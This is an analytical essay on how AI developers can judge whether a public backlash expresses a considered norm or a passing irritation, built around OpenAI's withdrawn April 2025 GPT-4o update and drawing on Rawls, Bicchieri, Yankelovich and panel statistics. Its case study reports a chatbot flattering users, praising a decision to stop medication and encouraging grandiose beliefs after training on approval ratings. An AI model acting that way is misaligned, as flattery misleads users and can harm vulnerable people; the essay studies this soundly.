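# How to tell whether a public backlash against AI behavior expresses a considered norm

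## Why a developer needs to know what a backlash expresses

A backlash against AI behavior is a burst of public objection to something an AI system does, or to a change in what it does. Chatbot companies face backlashes regularly because they keep revising products that hundreds of millions of people use every week. Sometimes the objectors hold a standard they would still defend after thinking it over, and sometimes they are just annoyed by a change they will stop noticing within a month. The developer usually has to respond before anyone knows which kind of objection it is.

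OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them even when this was inaccurate or bad for them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

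### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), starts with how the company trains an update. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the answers receive scores called reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

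For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The tests before release mostly went well. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the answers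 of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The dissent came from people whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it felt, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reported that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and excessive in its praise. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the team had only its impression to weigh against favorable numbers. The company relied on the numbers, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought was the biggest mistake of the episode.

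OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the weekend users posted many examples on social media. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT warmly encouraged a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to dampen the behavior. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day. By 2 May it was describing the launch as "the wrong call".

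### Approval in the moment, objection within days

So OpenAI had two conflicting readings of what its users wanted, both from users. Later experiments suggest that much of the approval in the A/B test was real rather than the result of a faulty test. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, whether they read hypothetical cases or chatted live. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

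The finding is not uniform, though. In the user studies of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the sycophantic versions scored no higher than an ordinary baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. Participants gave lower ratings to the version designed to be objective, which averaged 3.76 on satisfaction against 4.41 for the baseline. A developer who trains on such ratings will end up with a less blunt model even if users have little desire to be flattered.

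People may also approve of an AI's response and later think differently. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and looked for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In the feedback data, the conversations they flagged as moderate or severe had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. Some users who had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives regretted it almost at once, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred. But most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so time alone may not bring people to a better judgment.

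The public verdict on HH differed from the test result. Kelsey Piper, a Vox writer whom Nolan quotes, guessed that this was a repeat of New Coke, the 1985 reformulation of Coca-Cola that won taste tests and then met public protest. People probably prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but find it grating when every answer flatters. If that was the whole explanation, people were objecting to the amount of flattery, and a milder version would have satisfied them. Alternatively, the testers and the objectors may have been different people with different tastes, in which case a choice of personalities would suit both.

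The same person could also sincerely have given both verdicts. Someone who clicks thumbs-up is judging a single reply, but when they post an angry screenshot they may be judging how a chatbot ought to treat people, including people more fragile than themselves. That second judgment is a norm, a standard that people think others should follow too, as distinct from a wish about their own experience. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a setting that lets each user turn the flattery down satisfies a wish but does not address an objection to flattering *anyone*. In its first statement, OpenAI covered all of these readings by promising to train against sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let users choose among personalities.

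### What a developer can see

The signals that reach a developer are posts, ratings, cancellations, press coverage and complaints to regulators. They are useful for quite different purposes.

People post about problems quickly and in specific terms. In April 2025, their posts exposed within a weekend a fault that the offline evaluations and the A/B test had missed. But posts can't show how many people agree, and hostile posts are normal. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. Of the posts they scored for sentiment, 38% were negative and 20% positive, and for OpenAI the negative share rose from 27% to 46% over the period. A developer therefore has to compare posts from a bad week with posts from an ordinary week, when many are already negative.

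A negative comment also doesn't necessarily come from a dissatisfied customer. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments with satisfaction scores in two product surveys. Positive comments went with high satisfaction, but many satisfied users also left negative comments, most likely because they hoped for a fix. People also choose whether to comment, so commenters are not a random sample of users.

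Counting posts also hides the different reasons people have for objecting to the same behavior. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, gathered 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found the flattery a nuisance that delayed the answer. Others thought it was dangerous because it endorsed bad decisions and cut people off from friends who disagreed with them. Some who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought out the affirmation. A developer has to read the posts to separate complaints about nuisance from complaints about danger.

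Users rate a particular answer at the moment of use, which makes ratings useful for training, but ratings are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant and found ratings on 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. Consumers may rate answers more often than busy programmers do. The larger problem is that a rating records only whether one person liked one reply, so it misses harm that builds up over weeks or falls on someone else.

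Users give something up when they cancel, so a cancellation carries more weight than a click. But it comes late and, as Nam and colleagues note of retention figures generally, doesn't show the user's reason. People leave over price, and they stay because an employer pays or because the alternatives are worse. In Nam and colleagues' data, a user's mood correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether that user came back. Before the April release, the figures on returning users had been better for the version that the public then rejected.

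Press coverage carries an objection to people who have never used the product. Some of it adds evidence, but much of it repeats users' posts. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken reported for the BBC on a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking medication, and on another who said it had approved of sacrificing several animals to save a toaster. These were users' own accounts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. The developer gains no new evidence when more outlets run the same screenshot. The New York Times investigation provided a different kind of evidence, drawn from dozens of interviews, but it came out seven months later.

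Complaints to regulators take the most effort. A complainant normally has to describe a harm, and the complaint may lead to an inquiry with the power to obtain records. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people share the concern, because few users know where to file and an organized group can file many. The law also limits which complaints are made, since a person who merely finds a chatbot's flattery demeaning has no obvious office to write to. Lawsuits have similar limits and are slow. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI by November 2025. The parents of a California teenager who died in April of that year filed theirs in August.

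### Two ways to get it wrong

A developer who mistakes a passing irritation for a considered norm, or the reverse, does damage. People keep a considered norm when they are calm, informed and aware of what they give up by holding it, whereas they would drop a passing irritation with time, information or habit. A developer could know exactly how many people objected, and how angrily, without knowing whether they would still object after calming down and hearing the other side.

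The first risk is that a company changes its product in response to a passing irritation. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that it began nearly every reply with their name, and OpenAI told a model to use names less often. By late November, other users were complaining that ChatGPT never used their names, and one reported six conversations in a row without it. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reported in December that OpenAI was reversing course and that an employee, Justin Bleuel, admitted the company had "overcorrected". Nobody checked whether the September complaint would have faded, so the case doesn't prove that OpenAI reacted to a passing irritation, but it does show what can happen when a company does. The consequences here were small. OpenAI made two rounds of changes, and users who liked being called by name went some weeks without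 it. The consequences would be larger if a company removed a warning that bores most users but protects a few.

Ignoring a considered norm can do far more harm. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which had gains in math, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. Their count does not establish that flattery caused each crisis, or which version each person was using. But if the April objectors were stating a considered norm against flattering users, removing the worst version met only part of their objection, and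 the people harmed by the flattery that remained may never have complained.

A developer can't safely give way to every backlash, because backlashes contradict one another. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost a companion. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. A developer that always yielded would have removed the warmth in spring and restored it in summer. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported another protest in November 2026, over the retirement of a later model.

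### Four markers

What a developer needs is some observable sign that separates the two kinds of objection, and there are four main candidates.

- **Persistence:** the same people still object after news attention has gone.
- **Endorsement on reflection:** people stand by the objection after time, relevant facts, opposing reasons and costs have been put to them.
- **Cross-group agreement:** the objection has support within each of several groups that stand to gain or lose different things if the behavior changes, and not only in the pooled total.
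- **Consistency with earlier principles:** the objection follows from a general standard that the person stated before the disputed behavior became news.

Each of these markers raises or lowers the probability that a backlash expresses a considered norm, but none is proof. People can hold a petty grievance for years. When only one group holds a standard, its members may have thought about it very carefully, because they are the ones the behavior hurts.

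## What makes a norm considered

An objection expresses a considered norm if the objector is stating a norm and would still hold it after reflection. Philosophers disagree about what a norm is, and a developer will sort complaints somewhat differently depending on whose account it uses. The philosopher John Rawls and the pollster Daniel Yankelovich are the two most useful guides to what makes a judgment considered.

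### Norm, preference and grievance

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains norms through what people expect of one another. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, contrasts brushing one's teeth, which people do whatever they expect of others, with asking for pay in proportion to education, which makes little sense if one's co-workers go by seniority. The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives a formal definition. Take a rule R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P know that R applies to S, and prefer to follow it there on two conditions:

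- they believe that enough other people follow R, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation; and
- they believe that enough other people expect them to follow R, which is a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that those others may reward or punish them.

Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, for instance when everyone who would comply expects others not to.

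Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, which also applies to chatbots. Suppose two companies each decide whether their chatbot will flatter users, and flattery wins customers from a rival that doesn't flatter. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both flatter, each earns 1. If only one flatters, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. A company that cares only about earnings will flatter users whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A company that follows a norm against flattery most wants both to hold back, then both to flatter, then to be the only flatterer, and least of all to be the only one holding back. So it holds back if it expects its rival to, and otherwise flatters. Such a company learns from a public backlash what people expect of it, but not whether its rivals will comply.

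Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood give a rival account that requires no preference for complying. Gaus (2014) sets out their definition in a review of their 2013 book, both titled *Explaining Norms*. A principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant proportion of the group hold attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that the others do. The attitudes include believing that people ought to obey the principle and resenting those who don't. Brennan and his co-authors imagine a group in which everyone follows a rule while secretly wishing not to, and say the rule is still a norm, although nobody has the preference that Bicchieri requires.

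Gaus is unimpressed by this way of arguing. He judges a definition by whether it helps predict behavior, and Bicchieri's has done well in experiments. He also thinks Brennan and his co-authors leave out personal norms, such as the conviction of someone who would condemn slavery even if everyone around them accepted it.

The two accounts disagree about a practice that every chatbot company follows and most users condemn. For Brennan and his co-authors, users have a norm against the practice once they share the disapproval and know that they share it. On Bicchieri's account, the rule is for companies to follow, so it becomes a social norm only when enough of them would comply under the right expectations. A developer reading complaints doesn't need to settle this dispute. It needs to find the attitude that Brennan and his co-authors start from, the belief that companies *ought* to behave in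 a certain way, which one objector or millions may hold.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many ChatGPT users said roughly that "the chatbot is cold now". A user who says this may be expressing a preference, meaning that they liked the warm replies and want them back but have no view on how the chatbot should talk to anyone else.

Alternatively, the user may have a personal grievance. They spent months relying on a companion, perhaps paid for it, and the company changed it without warning. They think the company wronged them, and they want a remedy for themselves, either a refund or the old model back. Grievances usually rest on some norm, such as that sellers shouldn't alter what people have already bought, so it is hard to tell a grievance from a considered norm. One way is to ask whether the user would still object if the company restored their own companion but left everyone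 else's cold.

Someone who answers yes could be stating different norms. They may think that a chatbot ought to be kind to people in distress, or that no company should let people grow attached to a warm companion and then take it away. A chatbot that had been cold from its first day would violate the first norm but not the second. The word "cold" doesn't show which norm the user means.

Disapproval alone isn't enough for a norm. Brennan and his co-authors think that norms exist to make people accountable to one another, so that one person is entitled to demand something of another. Gaus remarks that he disapproves of eating sushi but doesn't hold sushi lovers to account. Some people who dislike a chatbot's manner probably also disapprove without holding anyone to account for it.

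### Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposes testing principles for settling conflicts of interest against the judgments of sensible people at their best. He calls these people competent judges. They are of normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, keep an open mind and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine what other people's interests mean to those people. Rawls does not define competent judges by the principles they accept, because he wants to use their judgments as evidence for principles.

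Even competent judges have bad days, so Rawls adds seven conditions that a judgment must meet before it counts as considered:

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than another.
- The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. Hypothetical cases do not count.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
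- The judge feels certain.
- The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
- The judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle.

Rawls includes the condition about principles because he wants to use people's judgments to test principles, and judgments derived from a principle could hardly test it. The condition about certainty is more practical. Rawls thinks we can learn more from judgments that people feel are right than from ones that confuse even the people who make them.

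In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls makes calm one of the conditions for a considered judgment. He excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgments are made in circumstances where the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply.

A user who posted an angry screenshot of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 would have met some of these conditions. The case was real, and the user probably felt certain and judged it without consciously applying an ethical principle. But posting a screenshot takes little inquiry into the facts, the users who valued the affirmation had not given their side, and nobody could yet know whether the judgment was stable.

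Rawls wanted to identify judgments that are likely to be correct. A developer who wants to know what a backlash expresses only needs to find out what people will stand by. People can stand by a mistaken norm, so even a perfect test for considered norms wouldn't establish that a company ought to comply.

### Reflective equilibrium

When considered judgments conflict with general principles, Rawls allows for revising either one. In his 1951 paper, he gives the example that people often condemn someone's character while also accepting that nobody deserves condemnation for traits they could not have chosen to be without. When someone points out the conflict, many decide that their judgment was wrong and keep the principle. In other cases, people keep the judgment and change the principle. *A Theory of Justice* uses the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches after weighing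 several sets of principles and either revising their judgments to fit one of them or keeping their original convictions.

Suppose a user thinks GPT-5 was wrong to give a grieving person a brisk answer, but also believes that a chatbot should not pretend to have feelings. On reflection, they notice that the warm replies they miss were full of such pretense. They could drop the complaint, narrow the principle to allow sympathetic wording as long as the chatbot doesn't claim to grieve, or realize that they wanted patience, which needs no pretense. Rawls observes that people give up a judgment more readily when they find an explanation that undermines their confidence in it. If this user realized that they had simply got used to the old model, the complaint might well fade and prove to have been a passing irritation.

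A researcher could show people only principles close to their existing views, which would tidy those views up, or every serious alternative with the arguments for it, which might overturn them. Rawls thinks moral philosophy needs the second exercise, but he doubts that anyone can complete it. He also leaves open whether everyone would reach the same conclusions, and whether a person's conclusions depend on where they start or the route they take. So a company that runs a reflection exercise learns what people think after hearing particular arguments, and other arguments might have led them to different views.

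He also compares the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can recognize a badly formed sentence even when they can't state the rule it breaks. By the same reasoning, a user may be right that a chatbot's behavior is wrong but give a poor explanation of why.

### From raw opinion to public judgment

Rawls describes how one careful person reaches a judgment, whereas Yankelovich spent decades studying whether and how whole publics do. *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (Yankelovich, 2004), a talk excerpted in *The Planning Report*, uses "raw opinion" for what people say when they have given a subject ten minutes. Their preferences are unstable, they contradict themselves, and they don't fully realize what their view would lead to. "Public judgment" is what they hold once they have fixed these flaws. A poll cannot distinguish the two, because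 70% support could be firm or could fall by more than half when people think about costs, as support for President Clinton's health plan did.

In an earlier article for *Fortune*, Yankelovich (1992), in *How Public Opinion Really Works*, divides the journey into seven stages:

1. People become aware of the issue.
2. They feel that it is urgent, and want someone to "Do something!"
3. They discover what the choices are.
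4. They resist the trade-offs and think wishfully.
5. They weigh the choices.
6. They take a stand intellectually.
7. They make a responsible judgment morally and emotionally.

Strong feeling can appear very early on this path, and Yankelovich warns that it doesn't show a view is settled. As an example of a serious misreading of public opinion, he cites a law Congress passed in 1988 to cap what older Americans paid for catastrophic hospital care. Polls had shown that 69% of them supported such a program. Legislators wrongly inferred that they would also accept the higher premiums to pay for it, and Congress repealed the law a year and a half later.

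Yankelovich thinks a complex issue takes at least ten years to pass through all the stages, though in 2004 he acknowledged that some take weeks and others centuries. In April 2025, users noticed ChatGPT's flattery and demanded its removal within days. That puts most of them at the stage of urgency. Few had faced a trade-off, and all of them could still wish for a chatbot that was honest with everyone else but encouraging to them.

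This creates a timing problem for AI companies. They replace models every few months, so the public will seldom finish thinking about one model's behavior before the company retires it. But people had dealt with flatterers, salesmen and false friends all their lives before April 2025, and may have had settled views about them. An objection to a new chatbot could be well considered on its first day if it applies an old judgment to a new case. This is the best reason to look at what people believed before the backlash.

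### Where the four markers come from

Each of the four markers turns one or more of these conditions into something a developer could observe.

| Marker | Condition in Rawls | Counterpart in Yankelovich |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Stability over time | Repairing unstable preferences |
| Endorsement on reflection | Calm, felt certainty, inquiry into the facts, all sides heard | Becoming aware of consequences; weighing the choices |
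| Cross-group agreement | No personal gain; the same verdict from different judges | Seeing the issue from several points of view |
| Consistency with earlier principles | Reflective equilibrium | Removing contradictions |

The translation in each row leaves something out. Persistence shows that the same people still object, but they may object out of habit. It also doesn't show that different judges reach the same verdict on similar cases, which is what Rawls wanted. To test for endorsement on reflection, researchers tend to give people information because that is the easy part. Yankelovich thinks pollsters and journalists greatly exaggerate the effect of information. He thinks people also have to work through their feelings and face painful trade-offs, and he is uneasy about how much rationality advocates of public deliberation assume.

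Cross-group agreement is the marker that changes Rawls's method most. Rawls includes only people with nothing to gain from the verdict. Using this marker means including everyone and checking whether those who would gain reach the same verdict as those who would lose. Rawls relies on a similar effect when he says that individual leanings tend to cancel out across many people's judgments on many cases.

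Using consistency with earlier principles as a marker of a considered norm seems to conflict with Rawls's requirement that people not derive their judgments from principles. The two are mostly compatible, because the test is whether a principle fits an objection that a person reached separately. They do conflict when someone objects to a chatbot only because they have a slogan ready, since the fit is then guaranteed and adds no evidence. Yankelovich also worries that people with perfectly coherent beliefs can be the last to notice that the world doesn't match them.

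### Does anger disqualify a judgment?

If a developer followed Rawls and set aside what people say when they are upset, it would set aside most of any backlash. Amia Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) suggests that this would be a serious mistake. The paper begins with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate in which James Baldwin spoke about what Black Americans had suffered. William F. Buckley did not deny the wrongs but replied that dwelling on them angrily would do Black people no good. Srinivasan answers that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits the facts, even when it is useless or harmful to the angry person.

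On this account, anger is apt only if someone has committed a real moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Anger also differs from disappointment in that an angry person sees a violation of how things ought to be, rather than only wishing things had gone otherwise. An angry complaint is therefore some evidence that a user is stating a norm rather than a preference.

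Two further points in Srinivasan's paper count against requiring a backlash to be calm before treating it as considered. First, she observes that bigots dismiss a woman's anger by attributing it to her character, and so never consider whether she is right. A developer who explains away every furious post as "users dislike change" makes a milder version of the same error. Second, a demand for calm most burdens people who have been wronged, because they must choose between responding fittingly and being heard, which Srinivasan calls affective injustice.

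The best reply is that people must still hold a considered norm once they are calm, but they need not have been calm when they first stated it. Srinivasan's conditions for apt anger help here, because nobody can tell from how angry a complaint is whether it meets them. In *Haters gonna hate*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2019) accepts the argument about aptness but says that we need an independent theory of morality to judge when anger is fitting. Srinivasan agrees that anger can be misplaced. The interview *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025) discusses anger that has no good grounds, and anger over real economic hardship that people direct at migrants who didn't cause it. Asking angry users again later, with the facts in hand, is a reasonable way to find out which kind of anger they had.

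Anger fades even when the judgment behind it doesn't, so "Was it wrong?" is a better question for researchers to ask than "Are you still angry?" They should also be lenient about the reasons people give. In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) disputes Srinivasan's requirement that a person's own reason for anger match the fact that justifies it. If Fakhoury is right, a user might say only that flattery is irritating, and their anger could still be apt because of what flattery does to vulnerable people.

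The reply works less well for people who are still being harmed. They may never become calm, so a developer has little choice but to investigate what they allege.

### Does a stake disqualify a judge?

Rawls also excludes people who stand to gain, because partiality is a known obstacle to justice. Applied to AI, this would exclude the parents who are suing OpenAI over their son's death and the users who lost a companion when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Only people the behavior never affected would be left to judge. The rule also isn't neutral among users, because those who enjoy flattery have a stake in keeping it, but a stake in the status quo is easy to overlook.

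Rawls gives part of an answer in conditions that people tend to overlook. Everyone concerned must have a fair chance to state their case before anyone judges it. A competent judge must also have "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict, which comes best from having lived with them. Judges who lack that experience must imagine the interest as if it were their own, and may not measure its worth by their own preferences. On this reading, the people harmed don't act as judges, but a judge who hasn't listened to their testimony doesn't meet Rawls's conditions.

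Rawls sets aside judgments from people who stand to gain or lose from the outcome. That standard would satisfy a court, but people harmed by a chatbot's behavior could fairly ask why a comfortable stranger's verdict should count as considered when theirs does not. Looking for agreement across groups treats them better because it excludes no one. The developer asks each group separately, so a larger group cannot outvote the people who were harmed. If the other groups agree with them, self-interest no longer explains the objection.

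An objection is harder to judge when people who weren't harmed don't share it. Those harmed may be few, and the majority may have failed to imagine their situation. Low agreement is then weak evidence against the objection, and a developer who treats it as strong evidence will mistake a considered norm for a passing irritation.

### If a norm is whatever a community sanctions

All of this assumes that a norm consists of what people believe, and that a backlash reveals it more or less accurately. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, starts instead from what people do. It defines a sanction as any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval. In this theory, a behavior is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or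 discourages its opposite, among strangers in general, not just within a family or circle of friends. The pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent.

Leibo and colleagues think people go on disagreeing and live together anyway, because they have ways of settling conflicts. They reject the idea that society has a deep shared objective and that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding. Their theory therefore makes it unlikely that there is a judgment everyone would reach on reflection. What counts as appropriate is often arbitrary and changes over time. It takes many people acting together to change it.

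On this view, a backlash helps to *make* the norm. Every hostile post about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was a sanction. One weekend of these posts did not establish a convention, but it set a precedent, which OpenAI probably strengthened by withdrawing the update and calling the launch wrong. If people react the same way to the next flattering chatbot, partly because they remember the last time, there will be a new norm against flattery. In August 2025, users pushed in the opposite direction when they punished OpenAI for a less flattering model. Someone who holds the sanction view might conclude that neither protest revealed a settled norm about a chatbot's warmth, because none existed.

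One advantage of this theory is that a company can observe sanctions, whereas it can only infer what people would think on reflection. The theory also covers norms that nobody can put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Public sanctions can also matter under the definition used by Brennan and his co-authors, which requires people to know that others share their attitude. Users who privately disliked flattery may have learned from the April posts that others disliked it too.

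Leibo and colleagues' theory is less convincing as a full account of norms. Bicchieri holds that a social norm may exist without anyone enforcing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes people who first adopt a norm and then become motivated to enforce it, so sanctions would at least sometimes be an effect of norms. People can also sanction, or fear sanctions, for a rule that few of them believe in. In Bicchieri's example, many women in a community may dislike wearing a veil, yet each wears it because she believes the others expect it, and takes their compliance as a sign of conviction. Online protest could work the same way, with users joining in because everyone else seems outraged. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards of appropriateness can keep bad behavior in place. So even if they are right about what a norm is, a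 developer can still ask whether the people enforcing it would defend it on reflection.

If the sanction view were correct, some of the four markers would be less useful than others. Endorsement on reflection would no longer be evidence that a norm exists, and it would wrongly count against norms that people follow but can't explain. It would still help in judging whether the norm deserves respect, and perhaps in predicting whether people will keep enforcing it. Consistency with earlier principles would also be weaker evidence, since norms can be arbitrary and can change, although people may extend an old pattern of disapproval to a new case more easily than they invent a new pattern.

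Cross-group agreement would still matter, but now because it would show how widely people sanction the behavior. Disapproval confined to one online community would count as that community's convention. Persistence would come closest to being part of the definition, because a pattern that people do not repeat is not a convention. But the same individuals would no longer have to keep objecting. A developer would instead watch whether people protest again when another company releases a flattering chatbot, even if none of the protesters had posted in April 2025.

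## Persistence after the news cycle

Persistence is the easiest marker for a company to apply, since all it has to do is wait. The case for it is a short argument:

1. A passing irritation fades when news attention fades.
2. A considered norm does not.
3. This objection has lasted longer than the attention did.
4. So it probably expresses a considered norm.

Inferring a considered norm from a lasting objection depends mainly on the assumption that irritations fade, since persistence would show very little if they often lasted too. A developer who concludes that people never really meant an objection because it died down is assuming that norms endure. Both assumptions have large exceptions. The developer also has to decide whether to look for persistence in news coverage, in the number of objectors, or in whether the same individuals keep objecting.

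### Coverage, totals and individuals

Coverage is the least useful of these signs of persistence, because it tends to fade whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first a problem is serious, but only experts and interest groups are worried. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident of a quick solution. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening, and others get bored. After that, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

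Downs thinks a problem is likely to go through this cycle if it hurts only a minority, if a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and if it is no longer exciting. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 fits quite well. Many users liked it, few came to serious harm, and screenshots of a chatbot praising silly business ideas become less amusing with repetition. On Downs's account, coverage would have faded even if the objectors were completely right.

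Attention still affects what institutions do. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the theory on American government organizations and found that they were most active during or just after the peak of public concern. But people can keep their opinion on an issue after they stop paying attention to it. Downs's own example was the environment, and he wondered how long Americans would stay interested in it. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* later described large majorities in every social group as deeply committed to a healthy environment, although most people's attention had moved on.

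A company could instead run the same poll twice and compare the share of users who object. This is better than counting articles, but the share can hold steady even when many users change their answers. Suppose 1,000 users answer a survey in the first week of a backlash and again in month six, and 600 object each time. This could happen if nobody changed their mind, but also if everyone answered the second survey at random, with a 60% chance of objecting. In the random case, about 360 of the original objectors would object again, and about 240 new objectors would replace those who stopped.

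To detect this, researchers survey a panel, meaning that they question the same people more than once, and compare each person's answers. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how far the answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of people who give the same answer both times. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people object each time. If 360 people object twice and 160 object neither time, observed agreement is 0.52. Chance agreement is the probability of objecting twice plus that of objecting neither time, if the two answers are unrelated. Here that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, which is also 0.52, so kappa is zero. If 540 of the original 600 object again, observed agreement is 0.88 and kappa is (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.75.

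| | Object both times | Only in week one | Only in month six | Neither time | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total steady, answers random | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Total steady, mostly the same people | 540 | 60 | 60 | 340 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Total halves, nobody new joins | 300 | 300 | 0 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A company that tracked only totals would misread two of these rows. When answers are random, it would see a steady 600 objectors and could even report, truthfully, that 60% of the people who objected in week one still did. When the total halves, it would think the objection was fading, even though 300 people have kept their view for six months and may well share a considered norm.

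### How often people contradict themselves

No real panel will produce a kappa of 1, because people contradict themselves within days even when nothing has happened to change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so that people would not recognize them.

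The analysis covers 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions held over about two weeks. On average, they gave an answer other than their usual one 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

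Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had found much the same with fewer people and more sessions. They ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analyzed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, but gave a different answer 12 to 14% of the time on pairs that divided people. They took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain them. Answers varied most when the two patients came out nearly equal by the person's own standards.

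Experts' judgments also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 scientists scored the same research idea twice, and the reliability of their scores was only 0.59, where 1 would be perfect.

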